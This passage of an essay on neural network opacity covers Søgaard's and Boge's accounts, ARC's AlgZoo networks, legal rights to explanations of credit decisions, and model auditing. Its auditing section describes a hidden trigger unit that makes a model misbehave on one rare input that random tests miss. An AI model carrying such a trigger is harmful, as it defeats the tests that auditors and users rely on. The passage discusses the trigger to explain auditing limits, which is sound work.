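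If that is right, opaque parameters cause an opaque rationale, and giving the parameters a meaning should also make the rationale clear. The two-switch network is a counterexample, but it is too small to show what happens in networks that do more.

### Adding one property at a time

Søgaard asks which properties of neural networks are enough to make them opaque. He calls a network "inference-opaque" if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. Being inference-opaque is nearly the same as having an opaque rationale. He calls a network "training-opaque" if experts cannot say how its parameters resulted from the training data.

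He considers five properties that other writers have blamed:

- Size: the network has a great many parameters.
- Continuity: it computes with values that vary smoothly, unlike yes-or-no answers.
- Nonlinearity: its output is not just a weighted sum of its inputs.
- Instrumentality: it relies on parameters that have no defined meaning, which is close to having opaque parameters.
- Incrementality: training adjusts the parameters on one small batch of cases after another, so the order of the cases can matter.

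Removing one property from a network wouldn't show whether that property causes opacity, because another property might keep the network opaque. Søgaard compares this to a book that is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences. Shortening the sentences wouldn't make the book easy. He therefore adds one property to a transparent model and asks whether the model has become opaque. He starts with small decision trees and small naive Bayes classifiers, which weigh the evidence from each input variable separately, using frequencies counted in the training data.

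| Property | Enough for opaque inference? | Enough for opaque training? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuity | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Instrumentality | No | No |
| Incrementality | No | Yes, unless the order of the cases provably makes no difference |

Nonlinearity and continuous values don't by themselves make a model hard to understand. Decision trees are nonlinear and naive Bayes computes with continuous values, yet small versions of both are easy to understand. To illustrate the effect of size, he imagines a movie review classifier that has the same problem as the spam filter. As reviews get longer, the list of words that matter becomes too long for anyone to hold in short-term memory.

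His argument about instrumentality is weaker than it needs to be. He compares a hidden unit to mass, which is shorthand for volume times density, and points out that a small decision tree with a question about mass is still transparent. But mass has a name and a familiar meaning, so adding it to a tree doesn't make the tree's numbers meaningless. A fairer test would add a quantity that nobody has a word for. Suppose the hospital computes

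z = 0.4 × temperature + 0.02 × pulse

and classes a patient as urgent if z is above 17.2. Nobody could say what a z of 17.2 is a measurement of. Even so, the rule fits in a sentence: at a pulse of 80, patients are urgent above 39 degrees, and the threshold falls by one degree for every 20 extra beats. A nurse could predict every decision from this, so Søgaard's conclusion survives the harder test. If z combined 50 variables, the sentence would be too long to use, and he would attribute that to size.

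Søgaard's conclusion about size is less secure. If the network that outputs 1 when an odd number of switches are on were built in the same way for 1,000 switches instead of ten, it would have 1,000 hidden units and just over a million parameters, but the same phrase would still predict every output. So a large model is not always opaque. Søgaard's argument also depends on the premise that many problems have no solution that uses only a few variables. The length of the shortest accurate description seems to matter more than the number of parameters, although the two often rise together in practice.

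His practical advice fits this reading. He doubts that making a network's values discrete or its calculations linear would help much, because the result would still be too big. Pruning can remove 95% of a network's parameters with little loss of performance, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000. He instead recommends much smaller surrogate models, and accepts that they will usually be less faithful to the original.

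One objection is that real networks have all these properties at once, and a property may contribute to opacity only in combination with others. Søgaard replies that several other kinds of model are also large, instrumental and incremental. One is the online random forest, which grows its trees as new data arrive. Small versions are clearly transparent. He had found no small model in the literature that was inference-opaque, so he proposes a "bold empirical hypothesis" that there are none. He admits he has no proof that size is the only cause.

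The reply works for small models, but the objection is mainly about large ones. In a large network, meaningless parameters can keep people from finding a short description even when one exists. Even in the small modular-addition network, the weights were only a list of numbers until someone recognized the waves in them. Opaque parameters may therefore help make the rationale opaque even if they don't do so alone, and a test that adds one property to a small model can't detect this.

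### What a network has learned about the world

Boge raises a different problem by distinguishing how a network learns from what it learns. He calls ignorance of what it learns "what-opacity", which arises when scientists have a network that makes good predictions but don't know which patterns in the data it uses.

His main examples come from particle physics. In 2014, Baldi and colleagues trained networks to pick out collisions of interest in simulated data. Some networks received only basic measurements, such as the momentum of particle tracks. Others also received quantities that physicists calculate from these measurements, such as the mass of a particle that has already decayed. The extra quantities helped only modestly, and Baldi's team concluded that the networks had learned most of this information from the basic measurements.

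Chang and colleagues later found a way to check what such a network relies on. They reweighted the simulated data so that a chosen quantity, such as the mass, no longer helped to tell the interesting collisions from the rest. In one version of the experiment, the network could no longer tell them apart, so it must have been relying on the mass. In another, it kept some of its ability until the team also removed a quantity related to the particles' directions. The team learned what the network was using without interpreting any of its weights, which is further evidence that people can make progress on the rationale while the parameters stay opaque.

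Boge nevertheless thinks that the lack of meaning matters. In the equation for a damped spring, one symbol stands for friction and another for the frequency, so a physicist can learn from the equation why the spring behaves as it does. Training adjusts a network's weights, but they don't describe any mechanism in nature. Physicists could find out what the networks in these experiments had learned because they already understood the simulated data. If a network learned a pattern that no theory had predicted, physicists might not know what to test for.

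This is compatible with Søgaard's claim about instrumentality, because he asks whether people can explain a model's outputs, whereas Boge asks whether the model helps them explain the world. The answers to these two questions can differ. For example, the decisions made by the lender's rule about capital letters are easy to predict, but the rule doesn't explain who repays a loan.

Boge and Søgaard disagree about whether what-opacity is unique to deep learning. Boge thinks it is. Søgaard objects that people commonly attribute inference-opacity to other methods too, including some that combine several models, so if Boge is right, what-opacity must differ subtly from inference-opacity. Søgaard doesn't try to say how. In *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, Gim uses Boge's distinction to argue that many explanation methods deal mainly with the visible computation and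 leave the learned structure largely unexplained. Other philosophers have also worked on defining opacity, including Raleigh and Knoks (2025) in *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks*.

### Finding the second-largest number

*AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks, includes some good candidates for counterexamples to Søgaard's hypothesis that no small model is opaque. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, released the collection in January 2026. Its networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and were trained on simple tasks. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they "more-or-less fully understand" has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters and failed to understand it fully.

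The task they have studied longest is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The networks are recurrent, meaning that they read the numbers one at a time and carry the values of their hidden units from one step to the next. For a list of two numbers, the second-largest is just the smaller one. ARC gives a version of this network, built by hand, that always gets the answer right. It has two hidden units, a and b. After the first number, x1, their values are

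a = ReLU(x1)

b = ReLU(−x1)

After the second number, x2, they become

a′ = ReLU(x2 − a + b)

b′ = ReLU(−x2 + a − b)

The score for the first position is a′ − b′, and the score for the second is b′ − a′. If the numbers are 3 and 5, then a is 3 and b is 0, so a′ is 2 and b′ is 0. The scores are 2 and −2, and the network correctly outputs the first position. Since a − b always equals x1, the calculation amounts to subtracting the first number from the second and checking whether the result is positive.

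The trained network has the same ten parameters, but with less tidy values, and it makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. To explain it, the researchers first rescaled its hidden units so that the weights from the input became 1 and −1. This reverses the kind of change that made the two-switch network hard to read. They then worked out that the network applies one of six linear formulas, depending on the pair of numbers. From these formulas they calculated an error rate very close to the measured one.

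ARC counts an explanation as good if it lets someone estimate the network's accuracy from its structure, without running it on examples. A stricter measure, called surprise accounting, adds up the coincidences that the explanation leaves unexplained. A check that could have gone either way costs one bit, and less likely results cost more:

| What the researchers checked in the trained network | Bits |
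|---|---|
| Whether each of the ten parameters is positive or negative | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between hidden units is larger or smaller than 1, ignoring its sign | 4 |
| Which of the two numbers counts for more in each of four formulas | 4 |
| That both numbers count equally, to within one part in 2,048, in each of the other two formulas | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

Training also selected these weights from many possible ones, and researchers can express how selective it was in bits. By this standard, they fully understand the model if their explanation contains no more bits of surprise than that. ARC thinks an explanation with 40 bits of surprise plausibly meets the standard.

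Checking every formula separately soon becomes impractical, because the number of formulas can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The 32-parameter network handles three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers had to use approximate symmetries to shorten the analysis. They are less sure that they fully understand this network, but they learned enough to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

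The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden units, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The researchers worked out approximately what five of its units do. One tracks the largest number before the latest one, and another tracks how far the latest number exceeds that. The other three involve the largest number so far, in two cases with one earlier number left out. In the list 4, 9, 6, for example, the maximum stays at 9 if the 4 or the 6 is left out but drops to 6 if the 9 is left out, which shows that 9 is the largest number and 6 the second-largest. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time but needs 22 hidden units. Most of the other 11 units in the trained network have many more connections, and the researchers could not match them to units in the handmade one.

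Readers of the post have since offered partial explanations. One described four of the units fairly accurately in terms of the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another reported that the network gets every answer right if all the numbers except the two largest are set to zero, which suggests that interference from the smaller numbers causes its mistakes. The same reader found that switching off almost any unit seriously damaged the network's performance. Hilton (2026) still described the collection as "uninterpreted models" in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk given on August 31 of that year.

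### Whether 432 parameters is small

These results don't straightforwardly refute Søgaard, partly because he never says how small a model must be to count as small. He could reply that nobody can hold 432 numbers in their head. But then his hypothesis needs a size threshold, because without one he could call any opaque model too large after the fact.

Parameter count is also a poor measure of how much a person has to follow. A linear model with 432 weights is much easier to understand than this recurrent network, because each weight in the linear model has the same effect whatever the others do. The recurrent network reuses most of its weights at every step, performing about 2,600 multiplications per list, with 160 places where a ReLU may set a value to zero. An eleventh number would add only 16 parameters, but the calculation would pass through all the hidden units once more. The sequence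 of ReLUs can therefore get longer with hardly any increase in size, whereas Søgaard argues that a long sequence is hard to follow because it is large. He concedes in a footnote that depth adds interactions and that some parameters have more complex roles than others.

The standards differ too. Søgaard asks whether an expert can say why, in general, the network gives its outputs. As with a good spam filter, anyone who knows the task could predict most of the network's answers without having seen it. The rule "It outputs the position of the second-largest number" predicts 95.3% of them. Many people would accept that rule as the reason for the outputs, but because it requires no knowledge of the network, a rationale would have to help with the remaining 4.7%. The report about interference from smaller numbers is a start, but it can't be used to predict which lists the network will get wrong.

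ARC's standard is more demanding because the explanation must account for the network's accuracy from its weights. It is less demanding in one respect, since a person need not understand the result. The researchers want an algorithm that produces such estimates automatically, and they say their approach may not be "interpretability" at all. A program could one day calculate the accuracy of the 432-parameter network from its weights without giving anyone a usable rationale.

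AlgZoo doesn't disprove the hypothesis as Søgaard states it, but makes it much less plausible as a guide to practice. The network is over a million times smaller than the language models people use, and its task can be described in a phrase, yet specialists who could inspect every number in it still couldn't explain how it works as a whole.

### Readable parts without a readable whole

The 432-parameter network is also evidence that a model's reasons can stay hidden even when some of its parts are understood. The researchers have exact formulas for what five of its units compute, but these don't adequately explain the whole network. The forest of 500 trees is a clearer example, because all of its thresholds are readable.

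Converting a network into readable questions doesn't help much either. Søgaard cites a 2022 result by Aytekin that neural networks can generally be rewritten as decision trees. Each question in the tree can test whether a weighted sum of the inputs is above a threshold, which is at least easier to interpret than a weight deep inside a network. But the tree may need a separate branch for each combination of active and inactive units. A network with 160 ReLU units has about 10^48 combinations. Most of them would never occur for any input, but even a tiny fraction would be too many to read.

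Ordinary software has the same problem. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* discusses climate models, which programmers assemble over many years from separate models of parts such as the oceans, the atmosphere and vegetation. To make the parts work together, they add kludges, local fixes with no basis in the theory. People wrote every line and can read it, but the kludges may change what the whole program computes, and then nobody knows exactly which algorithm it follows.

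Creel distinguishes three levels of transparency:

- Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program follows, in the sense of the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm.
- Run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a certain machine with certain data.

She argues that people can have any one of these without the others. She says a person can trace any program line by line and still not understand how the steps interact, and she argues that the same is true of someone who traces an image through every unit of a small neural network. She is responding to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who held that breaking a program into acceptable steps would also reveal its algorithm.

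Functional transparency is close to having a clear rationale. Structural transparency overlaps with having readable parameters, but a person could understand how a group of weights works together without being able to say what any single weight stands for. Run transparency is a separate matter. In Creel's example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon and corrupt the data. If a ray flipped a bit in a stored weight, a person who understood the network perfectly would still mispredict its output.

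A short program is the best case for someone who wants to understand both the individual steps and the whole computation. In 2024, Michaud and colleagues presented MIPS, a method designed to produce such a program automatically from a trained recurrent network. It looks for a way to rewrite the network's hidden values as whole numbers or bits, then searches for simple formulas that lead from one step to the next, and writes the result as Python code. It found working programs for 32 of the 62 algorithmic tasks they tried.

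For the two-number network from AlgZoo, such a conversion replaces ten parameters with one comparison, "subtract the first number from the second and check the sign", whose rationale is obvious. The original weights are still no easier to read one at a time. The program helps because it is short. A program with 100,000 lines of Python would have the same problem as the climate models, even though each line would be readable.

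### Why training produced these weights

Someone who understands a network's rationale and all its parameters may still not know why training produced that network rather than another. Søgaard shows that this is a separate question with a thought experiment. If training produces a network and someone else happens to get an identical one by drawing random starting weights, the two are equally easy or hard to explain, although the second was never trained.

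In his models, each kind of opacity can also occur without the other. A naive Bayes classifier with a million parameters is too large to grasp, even though anyone can calculate each parameter from frequencies in the data. A network with two parameters is easy to grasp, but their values may depend on millions of cases and on the order in which training presented them, and developers often don't record that order. The order doesn't matter for some incremental methods, such as ID5R, a relative of Quinlan's chess program that builds the same decision tree whatever the order of the examples.

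According to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, a researcher with a complete record of training (the code, the data and all the settings) can run it again but usually can't predict how a change will affect it. The paper compares training to complex systems in nature, such as populations of predators and prey, and identifies three sources of this difficulty.

Training is sensitive to the weights' starting values. In one set of experiments, changing only the range of the random starting values altered the error rate on new cases by about 12 percentage points. In another set, a network learned with one setting but not with a different one. The adjustment to each weight also depends on all the other weights, which are changing too, so researchers can't trace one weight's history separately and usually have to rely on experiments. Training is also sensitive to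 the data. Koh and Liang found that altering a single training image, too slightly for a person to notice, could reverse a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

According to the paper, a better understanding of training should also help to explain predictions. Some evidence supports this. For example, the learning algorithm Adam may help make single units slightly special. Explaining predictions doesn't seem to help much with understanding training. Researchers know how the modular-addition network adds, but that doesn't explain why training led to those five frequencies.

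The paper also suggests that some of this opacity may be impossible to remove, because the sensitivities that cause it are part of how networks learn. This is most convincing for sensitivity to the training data, since a network that didn't respond to its data couldn't learn from them. It is less convincing for sensitivity to the starting weights, because researchers have already found ways to set them that make training more reliable, even though they can't predict the weights that training will produce.

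## Which kind of openness a given purpose needs

Few people who deal with a model need to know everything about it. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) starts from Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, which says that a system is opaque only relative to a particular person at a particular time, when that person lacks knowledge that would explain it. Two people can therefore lack different knowledge about the same model.

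Zednik's example is a program that estimates the risk of lending to someone from details such as income, age and address. He sorts the people involved with it by which of four kinds of question they ask, a scheme he adapts from David Marr's work on vision. What-questions are about which outputs the program gives for which inputs. Why-questions are about which regularity in the world those outputs track, such as a link between low income and missed repayments. How-questions are about the steps from input to output, and where-questions are about which hardware carries out those steps.

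| Person | Question | Something she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Teller who enters the data | What? | Dates of birth start with the year |
| Employee who decides on the loan | Why? | An output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk |
| Applicant | Why? | Her low income counted against her |
| Regulator | Why? | Whether the program treats a foreign birthplace as a risk |
| Engineer | How, and sometimes where? | Which internal categories lead to the output |

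As Zednik points out, several of these people don't need to look inside the system. A clear rationale answers their questions. Whether the stored numbers mean anything matters mainly to the engineer, and even she will rarely want to interpret single weights, because she often can't tell in advance whether changing one will transform the program's behavior or have no visible effect.

A person's job is only a rough guide, however. A regulator who suspects one particular rule can run the program on pairs of applicants who differ only in birthplace. Another regulator may worry about misbehavior that nobody has thought of, and she has no such pairs to try. It is more reliable to ask what the person will do with the answer:

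1. If someone is keeping back information she needs, the first obstacle is withheld access.
2. If she wants to predict, challenge or check decisions on cases she can describe, she needs a rationale.
3. If she has to change how the model works, or rule out behavior on cases she can't describe, she has reason to want meaning in the internals.
4. If her question is about the world, she needs evidence from outside the model, whatever else she knows about it.

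### A €10 phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, so she had reason to ask why she was refused.

An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had infringed the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by not giving a woman "meaningful information about the logic involved", or at least not properly explaining why it couldn't. The court responsible for enforcing this finding then asked the EU's highest court what the company must do in practice.

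The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this question in February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her an algorithm or a detailed list of every step is not enough, because neither is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. Bird & Bird's *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection*, a law firm's commentary, quotes the judgment as calling for "simple ways to tell the data subject about the rationale behind" the decision.

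This makes sense for both kinds of opacity. The weights of a neural network would mean nothing to the customer, and she couldn't learn from the thresholds of a 500-tree forest why the company had turned her down. The Court suggests telling her to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which is the counterfactual half of the test for a rationale. The company can work this out by running the model on altered versions of her data, without interpreting the weights.

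But the words "actually applied" rule out a plausible account of some other procedure, such as a surrogate model that relies on different features. The judgment also seems to go further than Zednik expected in 2019. He thought the GDPR might entitle people to know which factors contributed to a decision, but that it did not extend to what-questions. How far a change in the data would change the result is partly a what-question.

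The Court addressed trade secrets separately. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law can't automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is involved. A judge may therefore see the full algorithm while the customer receives a short explanation, with each getting information they can use.

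### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a further right to an explanation. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 86*, the right applies when an organization bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organization must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The GDPR's rules on automated decisions concern those made without meaningful human involvement, but this right could help someone whose bank manager looked at an automated score and then made the decision himself. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

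Article 86 has formally applied since August 2, 2026, the date given on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page. But in July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, those rules now start on December 2, 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms both dates.

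Until then, a lender can argue that nobody can invoke the right because no system is legally high-risk yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. The lender's reading seems stronger, because the article requires a system to be both high-risk and listed. Even after December 2027, the Act will apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A bank could therefore keep an old scoring model outside Article 86 for years, although the GDPR would still apply to it.

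### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, entitle a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. According to the official commentary on the rule, the lender must name the factors that actually counted, even if their connection with creditworthiness is unclear to her. The commentary's example is the age of her car. A lender whose model penalized names typed in capital letters would have to say so. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

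The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the principal reasons. One is to compare the applicant with people who barely passed, and to name the factors on which she fell furthest behind them. Suppose a lender requires 85 points:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who barely passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Income | 30 | 38 | 8 |
| Payment history | 25 | 27 | 2 |
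| Total | 60 | 85 | 25 |

The lender could truthfully give length of residence and income as the two principal reasons. If the applicant then reached the average on both, she would have 83 points, and the lender would refuse her again. She can use the notice to spot an error in her file or a forbidden reason, but not to work out what would be enough for approval. For that she would need the kind of explanation the European court suggested.

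A neural network's output isn't a sum of separate points for each factor, so the lender needs another way to divide the result among the factors. Attribution scores such as SHAP's are one way, but changing a factor with a score of zero can still reverse the decision.

There is now less federal guidance on this problem. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) held that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give specific reasons. A later circular warned them not to choose the closest reason on a sample form if it wasn't the real one. The bureau withdrew the first circular on May 12, 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*, and Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) includes the second in the same withdrawal.

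Withdrawing guidance does not repeal the statute or the regulation. The National Consumer Law Center (2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. The bureau did amend Regulation B in April 2026, effective July 21. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) describes three major changes: the rule no longer recognizes liability for practices that merely have unequal effects, it defines the discouragement of applicants more narrowly, and it restricts special credit programs for disadvantaged groups. None of these removes the duty to give reasons. The first may make reasons more valuable, because an applicant who can't base a claim on unequal effects has more need to know which factors the lender's model used.

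### A hospital that nearly learned the wrong lesson

A model can be accurate on every available record and still be dangerous. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes a team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center that wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications, so that the hospital could treat the others as outpatients. The team tried neural networks and programs that produce readable rules, and the networks were right most often.

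One of the readable rules was to send home pneumonia patients who also had asthma, although doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern in the data was real because the hospital had always sent such patients to intensive care, where they almost never developed severe complications.

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care, 25% would die without it, and 10% of other patients die. A model trained on the hospital's records would correctly predict that asthma patients were less likely to die than other patients. If the hospital sent 100 asthma patients home on that basis, 25 would die instead of five. Testing the model on more of the hospital's records would not reveal the problem, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care.

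The machine learning researcher Rich Caruana and his colleagues, quoted in Nautilus, were sure that the networks had learned the same rule. This was a reasonable inference about a more accurate model trained on the same patients, but nobody had found the rule inside a network.

Caruana's team explained in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) why the researchers had set the network aside. They could have corrected for asthma once they knew about it, but they worried that the network might contain similar rules that nobody had noticed, so they chose a less accurate linear model. When Caruana's team later applied a more accurate kind of readable model to pneumonia data, it showed the same pattern for asthma and for some other conditions, such as a history of chest pain, which suggests that the worry was justified.

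The obstacle here was that the network's rationale was opaque. Anyone who already suspected the asthma rule could have tested the network by adding asthma to a patient's record and checking how the predicted risk changed. The readable model helped because doctors could see in it a rule they hadn't thought to test, in terms they could compare with what they knew about asthma. They didn't need to know what any weight in the network stood for.

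A preference for readable models isn't always this well founded. Dmitry Malioutov, an IBM researcher, offered an insurance company an accurate neural network and a less accurate set of rules. The company took the rules, and Malioutov told Nautilus that "they could relate to [it] more". Feeling at ease with a model is weak evidence that it is the better choice, though the rules may have been.

### Repairing a network

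An engineer who wants to fix a network needs to know what to change. Zednik describes work by Bau and colleagues on networks that generate pictures, for example of churches. Some pictures contained unwanted patches of texture. The researchers found the units responsible and switched them off, which removed the patches without spoiling the rest of the picture. Looking at more pictures would have shown how common the patches were, but not which units to switch off.

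Sometimes a network's outputs can't show which method it uses. In another of Zednik's examples, Hupkes and colleagues studied networks that read arithmetic expressions from left to right, such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). A network could work out the inner brackets first, which gives −1 as an intermediate result after the 3. Or it could keep a running total and flip the signs as needed, which gives 5 − 2 + 3 = 6 at the same point. Both methods give −1 as the final answer. The team trained a second network to read the intermediate result from the first one's activations, and the readings fitted the running total better. This answered the how-question, but as Zednik says, it isn't clear how to use such readings to change the network's behavior.

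Engineers can also repair a network by training it further, which often works well and doesn't require understanding it. Researchers who knew which weights to edit to change how a small language model completed emoticons still got better results from ordinary fine-tuning. But after further training, engineers know only that the behavior has changed on the cases someone checked. Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton, told Nautilus that when a task involves many decisions, as driving does, networks can't efficiently learn which of them caused a failure. An engineer who understands the parts can replace the one at fault.

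A circuit Adrian Thompson produced at the University of Sussex in 1996 is an extreme example. His software rearranged components over thousands of rounds until the circuit could tell two audio tones apart almost perfectly. Several components had no connection to the rest, yet the circuit failed without them. Thompson took it apart and found that it relied on slight electromagnetic interference between neighboring components. It stopped working when he copied the layout to another batch of components, or just changed the temperature. Tests on the original components at the original temperature could never have revealed this weakness, but an engineer who knew about the interference would have expected it.

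### Looking for behavior that no test has triggered

An auditor has a harder task if she must show that a model will *not* do something. Suppose she tries 10,000 randomly chosen inputs and sees no misbehavior. If the model misbehaves on a share p of all inputs, the chance of a clean result is

(1 − p)^10,000

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. She can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below three in 10,000. A model that answers a million requests a day could still misbehave 300 times a day. And the calculation holds only if her test inputs resemble the ones the model will get in use.

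Random tests are even less help if the misbehavior has a precise trigger. Imagine a model with 30 on-off switches as inputs and one extra hidden unit:

h = ReLU(x1 + x2 + … + x30 − 29)

This unit outputs 1 if all 30 switches are on and 0 otherwise, and its builder could use that 1 to set off any behavior. The switches have about 1.07 billion possible settings, so a million random tests have roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of including the one that turns the unit on. Someone who could read the unit's weights would see the trigger almost immediately.

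Zednik assigns examiners mostly why-questions, which suits a regulator who is examining a loan program and knows what discrimination looks like, but not this auditor, who can't describe the case she fears. Behavioral evidence can put an upper limit on how often a model fails in familiar conditions, and a search program can find some failures that random tests miss, but neither can rule out a trigger she has overlooked.

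That is a good reason to want meaning in the internals, but current methods can't find enough of it in large models. A trained network probably won't contain a unit as tidy as h, and current feature dictionaries miss so much that finding no suspicious feature isn't reassuring. For now, looking inside is more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out.

### When a scientist may need neither

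A chemist who uses a network to choose which compounds to test next may not need to understand it, since her experiments will show whether its suggestions were good. It is less clear whether a scientist who wants to understand the phenomenon itself can do without an explanation of the model.

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that a complex model can often help scientists understand the phenomenon it models. In her view, the usual limit on understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, rather than the model's complexity. She compares two complex networks, one that classifies skin lesions and one that supposedly infers people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Doctors have plenty of independent evidence that the appearance of a mole is related to skin cancer, so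 the first network can add to their understanding. Nothing comparable supports the idea that faces reveal sexual orientation, and reading the second network's weights would not supply that evidence. The network might be responding to grooming or to the way people pose.

Sullivan is right that meaningful weights are no substitute for evidence about the world, since the equations of a wrong theory can be readable too. She also accepts that a scientist needs at least a general idea of what the model responds to. A network for skin lesions shows why this matters. Researchers who worked on it later reported that it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, which doctors tend to place beside lesions that worry them. The medical link between moles and cancer still held, but the network was partly relying on a link between rulers and cancer. To know which link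 to check, a scientist needs some understanding of the model's rationale, even if she can't interpret its weights.

### Two sceptics

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Maya Krishnan doubts that there is a general black box problem. She argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want interpretability as a means to other ends, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. If they treat interpretability as the goal, they may overlook other ways to achieve those ends.

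In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), computer scientist Joshua Kroll objects to the idea of inscrutable software. He argues that people build systems for a purpose and can always understand their design, goals and assumptions at a high level. In his view, opacity often comes from the power of those who control a system. If they use a technology that isn't adequate for the task, he thinks we should call it malpractice, not blame the software for being inscrutable.

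Their arguments work best for credit decisions. Dun & Bradstreet had failed to explain a decision it had made itself, and a court could order it to give a better explanation without any advance in the study of neural networks. Krishnan's advice to start from the goal also fits the judgment, where the goal is that the customer can understand and challenge the decision. Here, though, that goal requires a rationale, because a statistical report showing that the company treats most people fairly would not help the customer challenge her own refusal.

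At the hospital, reading the asthma rule made people suspect a problem, and a reviewer has to suspect a problem before she can look for it in thousands of records. A careful review of the data would still be worthwhile whichever model the hospital used. Krishnan could fairly point out that doctors might have caught the rule by asking how the hospital had treated the patients in its records, and Kroll could fairly add that anyone who trains a model on such records has a duty to ask.

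The auditor's case is the hardest for Krishnan and Kroll. She wants to prevent harm, as Krishnan would expect, and she can pursue that goal by limiting what the model may do, monitoring it or keeping a person in charge of important decisions. These measures reduce the harm an unknown trigger could cause, but they don't show whether one exists. Knowing the system's purpose and design doesn't show it either, because training, not a person, set the weights. Kroll could reply that an organization shouldn't deploy a system whose behavior it can't vouch for. That is a sensible rule for high-stakes uses, but the organization would be withholding the system because nobody can yet say what it might do.
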